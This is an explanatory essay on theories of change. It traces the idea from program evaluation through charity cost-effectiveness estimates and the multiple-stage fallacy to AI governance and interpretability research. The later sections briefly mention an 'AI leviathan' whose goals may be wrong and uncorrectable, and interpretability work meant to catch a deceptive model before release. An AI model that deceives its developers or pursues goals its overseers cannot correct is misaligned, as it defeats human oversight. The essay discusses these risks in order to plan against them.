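Both sides were mostly describing diagrams that people chose to make. But Matt Lerner had just worked with one of America's ten largest foundations, where staff were required to put everything into a logic model. Some reports contained pages of tiny boxes and arrows that were too complicated to take in at a glance, yet too simple to be accurate. Lerner still believed in the method but suggested a limit of about twenty boxes.

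### Planners and Hayekians

Aird thought a diagram might reveal that a line of research the staff found fascinating had no clear path to doing good, and the group could then drop it. But he also linked to an argument that dropping such research might be a mistake.

In *Can we intentionally improve the world?*, the writer Julia Galef calls the two sides planners and Hayekians, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Planners choose an important problem and work out how to reduce it. Galef counts effective altruists among them and lists Swartz's post as reading on the value of planning. Hayekians reply that plans for improving the world have mostly failed, and that most improvements came from luck and from people pursuing their own ends. They argue that if everyone works only on projects they can justify in advance, nobody will find valuable projects that don't yet look valuable. They therefore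 advise people to work on what interests them and watch for chances to make it useful.

Galef's borderline case is Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, whose inventions included the laser. Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs and Charles Townes, a physicist who advised the lab, published its principles in 1958. Townes mainly wanted a better tool for studying molecules. He later recalled that Bell's patent lawyers at first saw no reason to patent the idea, because light had never mattered to telephone communication. Lasers now send most of the world's long-distance calls and internet traffic through glass fibres.

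The Hayekians are right that a strict rule requiring every project to have a mapped route to better telephones could easily have excluded the laser. But once people knew what a laser could do, backward planning became possible. In 1966 the engineers Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated that glass fibres could carry telephone calls if at least 1% of the light remained after each kilometre. Ordinary glass was far too cloudy, so researchers at the glassmaker Corning and elsewhere set out to make it clearer, and Corning exceeded that threshold in 1970.

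The laser is also a hand-picked success, like Karnofsky's examples of hits. And AT&T did have a plan of a kind, since it paid for the laboratory to get valuable inventions while giving researchers unusual freedom to choose their projects. A research group could similarly have a theory of change for the group as a whole without making every project fit it, which is close to the compromise Aird suggested.

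### Designing a plan and checking one

Weiss and Swartz both wanted people to fill in the missing steps. Weiss usually started with an existing program and wanted to test its steps, whereas Swartz started with a goal and no program, and wanted to find out what to do.

Alexander argues that working backward makes a planner less prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The Aspen method guards against the same habit by having planners choose activities only after the mapping. This is a good reason to plan backward, but planning backward doesn't protect anyone who already has a favourite answer. The Happier Lives Institute considered several alternatives and came back to nearly its original plan, which could mean that the plan was good or that the founders had found better reasons for what they already wanted to do.

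A carefully designed plan can also be wrong, and asking "how?" at every step won't reveal the mistake. Swartz's campaigner could find the right general, persuade him and get him a meeting with the committee chair, only to learn that the chair's vote depends on a shipyard back home. Weiss would have had someone check, after the first few meetings, whether any legislator had changed position.

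## Charity Entrepreneurship turns the chain into a calculation, 2018 to 2026

Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, researches ideas for new charities and trains people to start them. A charity that doesn't exist yet has no results, so the case for founding it depends heavily on its theory of change. The organisation's researchers put numbers on the steps in that theory and combine them into an estimate of how much good a dollar would do.

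Charity Entrepreneurship borrowed the theory of change directly from evaluators. Ambitious Impact's training guide for its researchers quotes Patricia Rogers's explanation of the term from Vogel's review for DFID. It also cites a 2012 paper by Stein and Valters, teaches "backward mapping", and recommends Rogers's UNICEF guide. The example that Charity Entrepreneurship uses to explain the method to funders comes from a 2017 lecture by Aparna Krishnan of J-PAL, a research centre based at MIT that runs randomized trials of antipoverty programs. Krishnan calls the logframe a "close cousin" of the theory of change and converts one into the other. She also distinguishes theory failure from implementation failure, as Suchman had fifty years earlier.

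Most of the guide's rules make each step specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. Researchers start from the goal, which must be valuable in itself, so they write "better health" rather than "more vaccinations". Each step names who acts, as in "parents bring children to immunization camps". Researchers must split a step such as "Government introduces regulation and enforces it", because governments often introduce regulation without enforcing it. They then list the assumption behind each arrow, the evidence for it and how likely it is to hold. The guide defines its words for probability, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

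### Lentils for vaccines

Krishnan's example is a program to vaccinate more children in Rajasthan, in northern India. Vaccines were free there, but a nurse was absent from the village health centre on 45% of working days, and a full course took at least five visits. The program held vaccination camps on a fixed day each month and rewarded parents who came.

*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010), the trial's own paper, reports that parents received a kilogram of raw lentils, worth about three-quarters of a day's wage, at each vaccination and a set of metal plates when the child finished the course. Charity Entrepreneurship's version for funders says instead that the reward was cash. Seva Mandir, the local charity that ran the camps, chose lentils over cash because they were nutritious and families could use them at once.

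The researchers randomly assigned 30 villages to camps alone, 30 to camps with rewards, and 74 to neither. About 18 months later they surveyed families with children aged one to three. In the villages with neither, 6% of the children were fully immunised. The other two groups compare as follows:

| | Camps alone | Camps with lentils and plates |
|---|---|---|
| Children who had at least one injection | 78% | 74% |
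| Of those, children who finished the course | 23% | 52% |
| All children fully immunised | 18% | 39% |

The lentils did not bring in more families the first time, but they more than doubled the share who finished. Krishnan had listed parents' trust in the camps as an assumption, and the first row suggests that it mostly held. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that parents had no strong objection to vaccines but kept putting off a trip that took time and might leave the child with a fever. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would have known that the lentils worked, but not which step they had changed.

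Rewards also halved the cost per fully immunised child, from $56 without lentils to $28 with them. The paper's abstract reverses these two figures. The cost fell because the nurse and assistant had to be there from 11 to 2 however many families came, and camps with lentils gave about 13 injections a day instead of four or five. If 6 in every 100 children would have finished the course without a camp, as in the villages that had none, each additional fully immunised child cost about $33 with lentils and $84 without.

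A charity that wants to copy the program elsewhere needs to know which parts of the chain depend on Rajasthan. Innovations for Poverty Action (2024), a research organisation that also runs trials, uses the lentils program to teach four steps:

1. Set out the theory of change.
2. Check whether the new place has similar needs and meets the theory's conditions.
3. Ask how strong the evidence is that people in general behave this way.
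4. Ask whether someone can carry the program out well there.

The second step could easily fail because a new charity could not copy the trust Seva Mandir had built over more than 50 years in the area. Immunisation rates also differ from place to place before any program begins. When researchers later tested incentives in Haryana, another northern state, parents reported that about 39% of children were fully immunised before the program started, which is the level Rajasthan had reached only with the lentils.

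The Haryana trial ran from 2016 to 2018 and covered about 295,000 children. According to Evidence Action's *Workshop Pre-Read*, researchers tested 75 combinations of incentives, text-message reminders and local ambassadors. Evidence Action's *Workshop Resources* (2026) reports that 22% more children were vaccinated each month in villages where residents had nominated the ambassadors as hubs for spreading information.

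### From a chain to a cost per life

To turn a theory of change into a cost-effectiveness analysis, a researcher needs the program's cost, the size of its effect at each step, and the chance that uncertain steps succeed. The table does this for an imaginary charity that copies the lentils program in villages with 1,000 young children. The second row comes from the trial. The 40% reduction is typical of those the guide suggests for trial results, which often shrink when a program expands. The last two figures are invented.

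| Step | Figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the villages | 1,000 | 1,000 children |
| Additional children fully immunised, as in the trial | 33 in 100 | 330 children |
| Reduction because trial results often shrink | 40% | 198 children |
| Deaths prevented among those children | 2 in 100 | 4 lives |
| Chance that the charity gets the program working | 50% | 2 lives |

If the charity spends $28 on each of 390 children, as the trial's figures imply, the total cost is about $10,900, or roughly $5,500 per life saved. That estimate includes the 40% reduction and the 50% chance of success, which are both judgments that no trial supplied. Without them, it would be about $1,650 per life saved, less than a third as much.

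A full analysis also includes the cost to governments and other charities, the chance that someone else would have done the work, and a discount for benefits that arrive later. The guide warns that a single mistake can badly distort the result, and its own formula for how many additional children would get a treatment for diarrhoea seems to contain one. It multiplies the number of children reached by the share already using the treatment, when it should use the share who aren't. If 80% already use it, the formula overstates the charity's effect fourfold.

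Estimates that are each correct can still add up to more than the actual benefit, as they did when the apples and the visiting nurse each got credit for the same gain. The guide's example is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that Charity Entrepreneurship helped found, which worked with the governments of Malawi and Madagascar to reduce lead in paint. If the project, Charity Entrepreneurship and its funders each claim the whole benefit but count only their own part of the cost, all three look more cost-effective than they are.

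### Multiplying the links

The guide also warns researchers against the "1% fallacy", which means adding a token 1% chance of success at the end of an optimistic estimate and calling the result cautious. If a plan depends on ten assumptions and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.098%, about a tenth of the assumed 1%.

This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the probability of the others, but often they aren't independent. Suppose a charity wants a country to limit the salt in processed food. A minister must support the limits, parliament must pass them, the regulator must get a budget, inspectors must test the food, and companies must change their recipes. Each link has a 60% chance of success.

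If the links are independent, the campaign's chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Adding a second independent route of the same kind, perhaps through a different ministry, raises the chance of at least one success to 15%. At the other extreme, if all five links depend on a single fact, such as whether the president cares about heart disease, they succeed or fail together and the chance is 60%.

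Most real campaigns fall somewhere in between. Suppose the next government has an even chance of being friendly. Each link has a 90% chance of succeeding under a friendly government and a 30% chance under a hostile one. The average for each link is still 60%, but the campaign now has a 30% chance of success, because a friendly government helps at every step.

| How the links are related | One route | Two routes |
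|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8% | 15% |
| All partly dependent on the next government | 30% | 42% |
| All succeed or fail together | 60% | 60% |

Shared causes make a single chain more likely to succeed but make a backup less useful. In the bottom row, the second route adds nothing, because whatever blocks the first also blocks the second. A charity that multiplies the probabilities of its links as if they were independent will underestimate one campaign's chance of success, and may then overestimate how much running several would improve the odds.

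### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. A 50% chance of getting through each stage gives a 1.6% chance of getting through all six. Trump won the nomination the following year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, used Silver's forecast as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky objected to the method. He thought people who break an event into stages tend to make three mistakes.

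The main mistake, described in a passage that Kaufman (2016) quotes in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is to multiply the wrong probabilities. The number for each stage should be the chance that it succeeds *given that every earlier stage has*. Once Trump had won several primaries, he was a much stronger candidate than when Silver judged his chances in August. People who know this may still adjust their numbers too little. They also tend to treat every stage as necessary when there is some way around it.

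Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates how hard the adjustment is. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Both numbers would have sounded overconfident to someone who hadn't seen the market price. Slight caution at each step can make the final estimate far too low. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, all ten will succeed about 90% of the time, but a cautious person who writes 90% for each will estimate 35%.

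A salt report that Ambitious Impact gives trainees to criticise shows how the same mistake could enter a charity's estimate. According to the report, most food producers will likely obey new limits if they expect enforcement, companies can likely change their recipes if they get technical help, and food will very likely contain less salt if they do. Multiplying the midpoints of the three probability ranges gives 40%. But a company that obeys the limits has already changed its recipes and reduced the salt in its food. Once the first step succeeds, the other two are almost certain, so the right answer is close to the first step's midpoint of 68%.

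The report is vaguest about the chance of changing the policy in the first place, which is where precision matters most. It says there "may be a chance", and only later gives another research group's estimate that organisations succeed in about 15% of attempts.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky's "egregious example" was Kaufman's own estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman had already made a later version that left out the steps most likely to succeed. Other readers objected to the name because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. They pointed out that the fallacy lies in the numbers people choose.

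Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far. In the Rajasthan trial, multiplying the share of children who started by the share who finished gives the right answer because the researchers measured the second share only among children who had started. Charities rarely have figures that good for a policy campaign, but they can compare the probability they calculate with how often similar campaigns succeed. If a charity calculates a 1% chance of success and similar campaigns succeed 15% of the time, it has probably counted some of the same doubts twice.

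Charities seeking money are more likely to make the opposite error. They may leave out a step, which has the same effect as giving it a 100% chance of success.

### When the numbers are too uncertain

Founders Pledge uses chains like these to think about climate grants, but it has largely given up on using them to estimate how much good a grant will do. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, go through four uncertainties behind a typical grant for policy advocacy:

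| Question | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Would someone else have funded the work? | 3 times |
| Will the work change policy, and by how much? | 10 times |
| Will the policy have the intended effect at home? | 10 times |
| Will that effect spread to other countries? | 10 times |

They multiply these to get a total of about 3,000 times, assuming the four are independent, but this overstates the combined uncertainty. The full range runs from a grant for which everything goes as badly as possible to one for which everything goes as well as possible, and independent factors rarely all turn out badly or all turn out well. If each range covers 90% of the likely values and the values are spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is about 60 times. That is still too wide to help a donor much, because a grant that prevents a ton of emissions for somewhere between $1 and $60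 could be a bargain or fairly ordinary.

The Ambitious Impact guide makes a similar mistake about worst cases. It correctly says that if a researcher chooses five pessimistic values, each 95% likely to be worse than the truth, there is a 23% chance that at least one isn't pessimistic enough. It then concludes that the overall estimate is too optimistic to count as a worst case. But that estimate is the product of all five values, so it is too optimistic only if the one bad guess outweighs the caution in the other four. If the five are similar and independent, the chance of that is well under 1%.

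Funders can compare two grants even when they can't measure the impact of either. Ackva and colleagues imagine one charity that campaigns for carbon removal in Europe and another that supports advanced geothermal energy in the United States. Nobody knows how much a dollar of advocacy achieves, but this uncertainty affects both charities in much the same way, so it mostly cancels out when they are compared. The geothermal charity did better in 91% of their simulations.

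The 91% figure is a result of the model rather than a track record. Part of the geothermal charity's lead comes from the researchers' judgment, which they call preliminary, that it would be more useful in futures where climate damage is severe. A donor also can't use the comparison between the two charities to decide whether to fund either of them instead of bed nets.

For charities that aim to protect the long-term future, Founders Pledge used to estimate absolute value in "Petrov points". One point meant improving the value of the whole future by a hundred-millionth of a percent per million dollars. The name honours Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The system required long meetings, and the numbers were based on little evidence. Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*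 describes the replacement, which is based on the rating system for chess players.

Researchers compare two charities at a time and decide which is better. They must justify each choice by citing features that tend to make grants in that field more effective, such as influencing government spending instead of relying on the charity's own budget. Every charity starts at 1,000 points, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, with more points for beating a highly rated charity. In a comparison between two new charities, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. Founders Pledge then converts the scores so that a gap of 200 points means one charity is ten times as good as the other.

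The conversion is the weakest part of this system. In chess, a player with a 200-point lead should score about three-quarters of the available points. The lead measures how often one side wins, not by how much. If charity A is only slightly better than charity B, but everyone can see it, A will win every comparison and the gap in their ratings will keep growing until A looks ten times as good. Founders Pledge is considering recording the outcomes as probabilities, which would show when researchers were unsure but still wouldn't record the size of the difference. The comparisons are more useful for ranking charities than for deciding how much more money the best one deserves.

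### A charity that closed itself

The Maternal Health Initiative came out of Charity Entrepreneurship's 2022 program. Its founders, Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson, wanted to train nurses and midwives in northern Ghana to discuss contraception with women who had recently given birth. Their theory had four main steps:

1. Health workers offer advice on contraception during routine appointments.
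2. More women use contraception.
3. Fewer women become pregnant again too soon.
4. Fewer mothers and babies die.

The Maternal Health Initiative estimated that spacing pregnancies more than two years apart could reduce maternal deaths by 32% and newborn deaths by 21%. In November 2023 the founders published a review of their first year with plans for 2024. They expected to save a year of healthy life for less than $100, which would have made the charity competitive with some of the best in global health.

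Four months later they announced that they were closing. They said in their closing post that the results of two pilots, along with a better understanding of the research, had convinced them that the program was not among the most cost-effective available. Advice after birth does lead more women to use contraception, so the second step of the chain was sound, but the third step was not. Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning*, an article from the charity's side, cites a series of recent studies that found little or no effect on unintended pregnancies.

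One possible explanation is that many women are already unlikely to conceive in the months after a birth, because they are breastfeeding or abstaining from sex. Suppose the founders had expected 30 of every 100 new contraceptive users to avoid a pregnancy that would have come too soon, and the true number was 3. The cost of saving a year of healthy life would rise from $100 to $1,000, even if every nurse did the job perfectly.

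The program was already running at 18 health facilities, and major institutions recommended the approach as proven. An evaluator who counted advice sessions and contraceptives would probably have called it a success. The founders discovered the problem because they treated "uses contraception" and "avoids a pregnancy" as separate steps and looked for evidence on both. Much of that evidence came from other people's studies, so a charity with the same theory might be able to check the theory before hiring anyone.

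One closure doesn't show how often charities act on bad news. *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls in the rest of its title for more founders to follow her lead, which suggests that few do. The Maternal Health Initiative still had money when it closed, and the founders passed it to other organisations.

In July 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship published a theory of change for its founder training program and noticed a related weakness in its own work. Several pieces of its evidence counted a charity as successful if it had raised money. That assumes funders choose well, but a weak charity can keep raising money for years. Charity Entrepreneurship therefore planned outside evaluations of its more established charities for 2024.

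## AI governance researchers state their theories of impact, 2018 to 2024

People who work on AI governance study how humanity makes decisions about AI and which institutions would improve those decisions. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or otherwise destroy humanity's long-term potential. Swartz's campaigner could count the votes for a smaller defense budget and try again the next year, but people who work on AI governance may not get another try, because after such a catastrophe it would be too late to correct the plan.

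If an AI catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody will be able to tell why. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without AI governance work and 9% with it. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the work helps, and then sees the world come through safely, should become only 50.3% confident. Researchers took 20 years to measure how deworming affected earnings in Kenya, but they had a comparison group and eventually got a result. AI governance researchers have only one world to observe. A theory of change in their field, often called a theory of impact, therefore has to rest on its reasoning and on interim outcomes.

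### What to prepare for

In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led a research group on AI governance at Oxford, published an agenda of questions for the field. An essay two years later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), explains how research on such questions is supposed to help. It describes three views of what advanced AI will be like, each of which suggests different people to work with:

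| Perspective | What advanced AI looks like | Where to put effort |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few agents far more capable than people | The few groups most likely to build it, and their safety expertise |
| Ecology | Many systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations | A wider range of developers, experts and institutions |
| General purpose technology | Something like electricity, which changes economies, armies and politics | Existing institutions, and people who understand them |

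Dafoe thought that people worried about extinction paid too little attention to the last two. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, though no single driver or carmaker is to blame for either. AI could similarly do harm without anyone misusing it or making an obvious mistake. For example, better sensors might make it easier to find a rival's nuclear weapons, which could tempt a government to strike first. Dafoe compared work on such indirect causes to policies that reduce smoking, which can prevent more cancer deaths than money spent on chemotherapy.

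Dafoe wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island", because nobody knows which perspective will matter most. This broad view partly eases the problem of a single future outcome, because people can watch an arms race or a loss of privacy develop. But it makes backward mapping harder. Swartz knew that Congress would decide the defense budget, but AI governance researchers don't know who will make the important decisions about AI or what they will be.

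### Written answers or capable people

In Dafoe's solution, research produces assets that help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or an AI researcher. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also trusted advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, and connections to people in power.

Under what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly because it produces written answers to specific questions. The model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what a useful result would be. Dafoe thought it badly undervalued AI governance research, and estimated that perhaps 80% of that research's value came from assets other than written answers.

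Under the alternative, the field-building model, a project's impact includes bringing in new kinds of expertise, making researchers more competent, giving thoughtful people authority, expanding the network, and training and placing junior staff. A funder that wants to know how inspectors could detect a secret attempt to train a powerful AI system might pay two experienced engineers for a three-month study under the product model, or three junior researchers for a year under the field-building model. The junior researchers' report could be worse, but three more people would then understand the problem and know the officials who deal with it.

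The two models often favour the same projects. Dafoe argues that focusing on good research may still be the best way to build the field, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify them partly by the trained people and new companies they produce.

Dafoe offers no calculation for the 80%, so it is best read as a judgment that written answers are the smaller part. He puts the share of written answers higher for technical AI safety research, but still below half. The essay also notes that researchers have an incentive to promote the product model, because a concrete story helps them win grants. They may have a similar incentive to promote field-building, because it lets a research group claim success even if nobody reads its papers.

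### Why write a plan that will fail?

Dafoe's main example is international control of AI, which might become necessary if countries compete dangerously to develop it, especially for military use. The right arrangement would depend on which governments were strong, what the technology could do, how leaders saw the risks and which parts of AI development anyone could control. Dafoe considers any plan written many years in advance "almost guaranteed to fail".

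But trying to write one could still teach people about the likely complications and possible solutions. The essay quotes Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Dafoe had learned a great deal about international control that was hard to write down but could be applied when a particular situation arose.

The history of nuclear weapons illustrates both points. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the attempts to achieve it in 1945 and 1946 depended on details no one could have predicted, including spying, disputes over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations and the characters of a few officials. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, needed the technical skill of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had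 run the bomb project, nearly blocked it. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly.

The example is good evidence that a plan from 1913 would have been useless in 1946. It is weaker evidence for building a field, because the experts were available, they wrote an impressive plan, and the arms race happened anyway. The research group Convergence Analysis describes another case, in which the physicist Niels Bohr had the credibility to interest President Roosevelt in an agreement with the Soviet Union, but the effort failed after a bad meeting with Winston Churchill. Dafoe could reply that Bohr needed allies in London too. But the model can't be tested if every failure is taken to show only that the field needed more people.

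### What would show that field-building doesn't work?

A paper on AI treaties that no official reads has failed under the product model. It may still have succeeded under the field-building model if its author learned about treaties, met two diplomats and trained an assistant. Weiss had warned about theories like the field-building model, which can fit any result.

An evaluator could test the model by studying decisions that governments and companies have already made about AI. Process tracing could show whether the decision-makers relied on advisers they trusted or on reports by people they had never met. If most of the influence came from reports, 80% would be too high.

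Another approach is to compare the people a program trains with similar people it doesn't. If eight of 20 research fellows are advising on AI policy five years later, but so are six of the 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place, the program has added only about two advisers. Even then, someone would have to judge whether those two gave better advice than the people who would otherwise have had their jobs. An official with a background in antitrust or arms control might do as well after a few months of briefings.

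Dafoe recognised that the model also has a limit, because written answers become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent. Someone drafting the constitution of a new institution, for example, needs actual text. By 2023 there was some reason to think the field had produced too little of this kind of writing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, found more organised work on what the problem was than on concrete proposals. That doesn't show how the field should have divided its money, which people were openly disputing by 2025 in a debate about research and advocacy.

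### Fifteen perspectives and a shared vocabulary

People in the field also disagreed about what they were trying to bring about. In *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, part of a series that began in July 2022, Maas (2022) set out to compare 15 approaches. The series was to cover each approach's assumptions about technology and politics, theory of victory, rough story of impact, internal disagreements, historical analogies for and against it, and recommended actions.

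This is close to a theory of change, but the assumptions come first, whereas the logical framework puts them in the last column. Here the assumptions can determine the whole plan. For example, someone who expects powerful AI within three years has little reason to pursue a treaty that would take twenty years to negotiate.

Maas then reviewed the field's terms in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), which covers five terms for theories of change. In one of its definitions, a theory of change defines long-term goals and then maps backward from them. This nearly repeats the wording of the Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003), which teach the same backward mapping as the Aspen roundtable. Maas may have found the wording at second hand, but the definition came from program evaluators, not AI governance researchers.

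Other definitions in the review are closer to that of Dafoe, whom Maas quotes. The table below applies some of these definitions to an invented case in which outsiders want an AI company to test its models more carefully before release.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key actor | Someone whose decisions strongly affect how advanced AI turns out | The company's chief executive |
| Key decision | An important choice that is hard to reverse | Whether to release a model that others can copy |
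| Lever | A tool the key actor can use | A rule that no model goes out before it passes certain tests |
| Pathway | A way for other people to influence the key actor | Advice from a panel of outside experts |
| Asset | Something those people can use to do so | The panel's reputation and its research on testing |
| Product | An asset in the form of a specific proposal | A draft of the rule |
| Critical moment | A time when decisions have unusually large effects | The weeks before release |

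Maas's terms divide the path from asset to decision into more steps, which makes it easier to see where a plan could fail. The panel might have an excellent draft but no way to reach the chief executive. Or it might persuade the chief executive, then learn that the board controls releases.

Maas also suggests the term "strategic approach" for a group of related views that share assumptions, a theory of victory, a reading of history and a set of intermediate goals. Evaluators' definitions of a theory of change don't usually include history. Evaluators of a job training program can study last year's trainees, but people planning for advanced AI have no previous cases, so they rely on analogies with nuclear weapons and other technologies. An analogy is much weaker evidence than a trial, and planners can easily choose one that supports their plan. Asking for counterexamples too, as Maas did in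 the series, is a sensible precaution.

### A map of who does what

In 2022 a group of AI policy practitioners posted a map of 17 common activities in the field, based mainly on experience in Europe and the United States. The longest route on the map, through legislation, uses 13 of the activities. Maas's literature review lists the map as a guide to influencing key actors.

Researchers first decide which broad problems matter and then study specific questions. Think tanks, interest groups or agencies turn the findings into recommendations, and advocates take these to lawmakers. If a law passes, regulators write guidance and standards bodies specify what compliance means in practice. Inside a company, compliance staff interpret the rules, executives adjust strategy, quality teams change procedures, and managers change how engineers develop AI. Inspectors check the results, and years later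 someone may evaluate the policy.

The strategy researcher is ten steps away from the manager who directs the engineers. The map also shows two shorter routes. Several companies can form a coalition and agree on standards for themselves, or employees can persuade their own company to change its policies. A researcher with good contacts inside a company might therefore do better to start with that company, though its promise may not bind its competitors.

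The map resembles a logic model. It shows who comes next, but not why a lawmaker should listen to an advocate or why a rule would make AI safer. A company could follow every rule and still build something dangerous if the rules required the wrong tests.

The map also leaves out several areas, including military policy and trade in computer chips. One reader asked why journalists and filmmakers were missing. One of the map's creators replied that they had seen little sign of them influencing AI governance, and that such work could backfire. Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, helped start the American consumer movement, but it arguably led businesses to organise against regulation.

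### How would the problem end?

A company's compliance with a rule may not show whether the larger problem is closer to being solved. In 2024 Convergence Analysis proposed that AI governance groups state a theory of victory, a term from warfare. Its version consists of an "endgame", in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, and a strategy for getting there.

The endgame must last for a very long time and leave humanity free to choose its future, so a permanent dictatorship wouldn't qualify even if it prevented extinction. The strategy must be plausible and tell people what to do, so hoping for a technical barrier that stops AI progress doesn't count. The whole theory should also work in a range of scenarios, which may mean using different strategies for different scenarios.

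Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The lower end of that range is lax. If a catastrophe is equally likely every year, an expected time to failure of 300 years means a 28% chance of one within a century. At 3,000 years, the chance is about 3%.

The group discusses three candidates without choosing between them:

| Theory of victory | Endgame | Strategy | Main difficulties |
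|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody develops AI beyond a set limit | An international agreement, with tight control over the computing power needed to train AI | Countries want the military and economic benefits, and enforcement would need unprecedented cooperation |
| AI leviathan | A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency using one, stops anyone else from building dangerous AI | The first developer imposes it, or several developers agree to create it | The system may pursue the wrong goals, and people may be unable to correct mistakes in its design |
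| Defensive acceleration | Protective uses of AI stay ahead of harmful ones | Governments fund and reward defensive technology, and slow or ban offensive technology | Companies follow profit, and it is often unclear beforehand which technologies favour defence |

The first two have precedents in the nuclear age. Bohr and others wanted countries to agree on how to control the bomb. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Einstein rejected a preventive war because even a victory would leave Europe in ruins. The term "defensive acceleration" comes from Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This approach has no close nuclear equivalent, since one nuclear weapon can't defend against another already on its way.

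Stating the theories this clearly makes mistakes easier to find. Convergence Analysis writes that a leviathan isn't worth building if the chance that the AI has bad goals exceeds the chance that a moratorium would succeed without it. The rule should instead compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of bad goals and the moratorium has a 20% chance of success. Under the original rule, the leviathan isn't worth building, even though it would succeed 70% of the time if bad goals are the only way it can fail.

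### Three theories of one treaty

People often use "theory of victory", "theory of change" and "theory of impact" loosely, but distinguishing them is useful. Convergence Analysis's definition of a theory of victory includes a strategy, so it overlaps with a theory of change. Suppose a researcher is working on ways to detect large AI training runs, in the hope of an international moratorium.

| | What it explains | In this case | What could show it wrong |
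|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of victory | What the solved state is, and what keeps it solved | No country can train AI above the limit in secret, because inspectors track the necessary chips and other countries respond to cheating | Chips or training methods improve so much that a small hidden site is enough |
| Theory of change | How the world gets there from here | Engineers develop reliable inspections, the United States and China test them, both sign a treaty, and other countries join | The tests work, but neither government will give up a possible lead |
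| Theory of impact | How one piece of work helps | The researcher publishes a detection method, and negotiators adopt it because they have nothing as good | Government laboratories already have a better method |

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The researcher could supply the decisive method for a treaty that collapses ten years later, or the paper could prove unnecessary to a treaty that lasts for centuries. Only the theory of impact can justify funding this researcher, but much of that justification depends on the other two, because a better detection method might achieve very little if the moratorium would collapse anyway.

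### Working without an agreed ending

Convergence Analysis argues that having one positive goal is easier than avoiding many separate dangers. It compares this to the London System, a standard arrangement of pieces that chess beginners can learn instead of memorising every opening trap. But players use the London System to start a game without knowing how the game will end, so it is a better analogy for the general preparation that LessWrong's critics of backchaining recommended.

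The group suggests that people who can't choose a theory of victory might prefer work that helps several of them, such as raising public awareness of the risks or strengthening AI governance organisations. This is close to Dafoe's field-building. Naming the endgames still helps, because it can reveal when two groups are working against each other. For example, a campaign to help one country win the race to powerful AI could make an international moratorium much harder to negotiate.

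*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, later made this kind of comparison for nine "strategic visions". It found that some policies, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, are desirable under nearly all of them. Increasing America's lead over China is less valuable under visions that depend on a balance of power. A funder can therefore support cybersecurity without deciding how the transition to advanced AI should end, but it needs to decide whether it wants a balance of power before paying to extend America's lead.

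## Technical AI safety groups explain how their work should help, 2020 to 2026

Technical AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. They can test some of their ideas on existing models within days, which people in AI governance can rarely do. But a laboratory result prevents a catastrophe only if someone at a company or in government hears about it, believes it and makes a different decision. Dafoe expected governance research to help in a similar way, through the people who use it.

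### Nineteen reasons to look inside a model

An AI model is a huge set of numbers adjusted by training, and even its developers can't tell from the numbers why it does what it does. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside it. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, collected 19 arguments for how this could reduce existential risk. Researchers might learn why a model misbehaves and fix it faster, or catch a deceptive model before its release. A real example of dangerous behaviour might persuade sceptics to slow down. Rival companies might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. The list also includes the question of whether understanding a black box needs a theory of impact at all.

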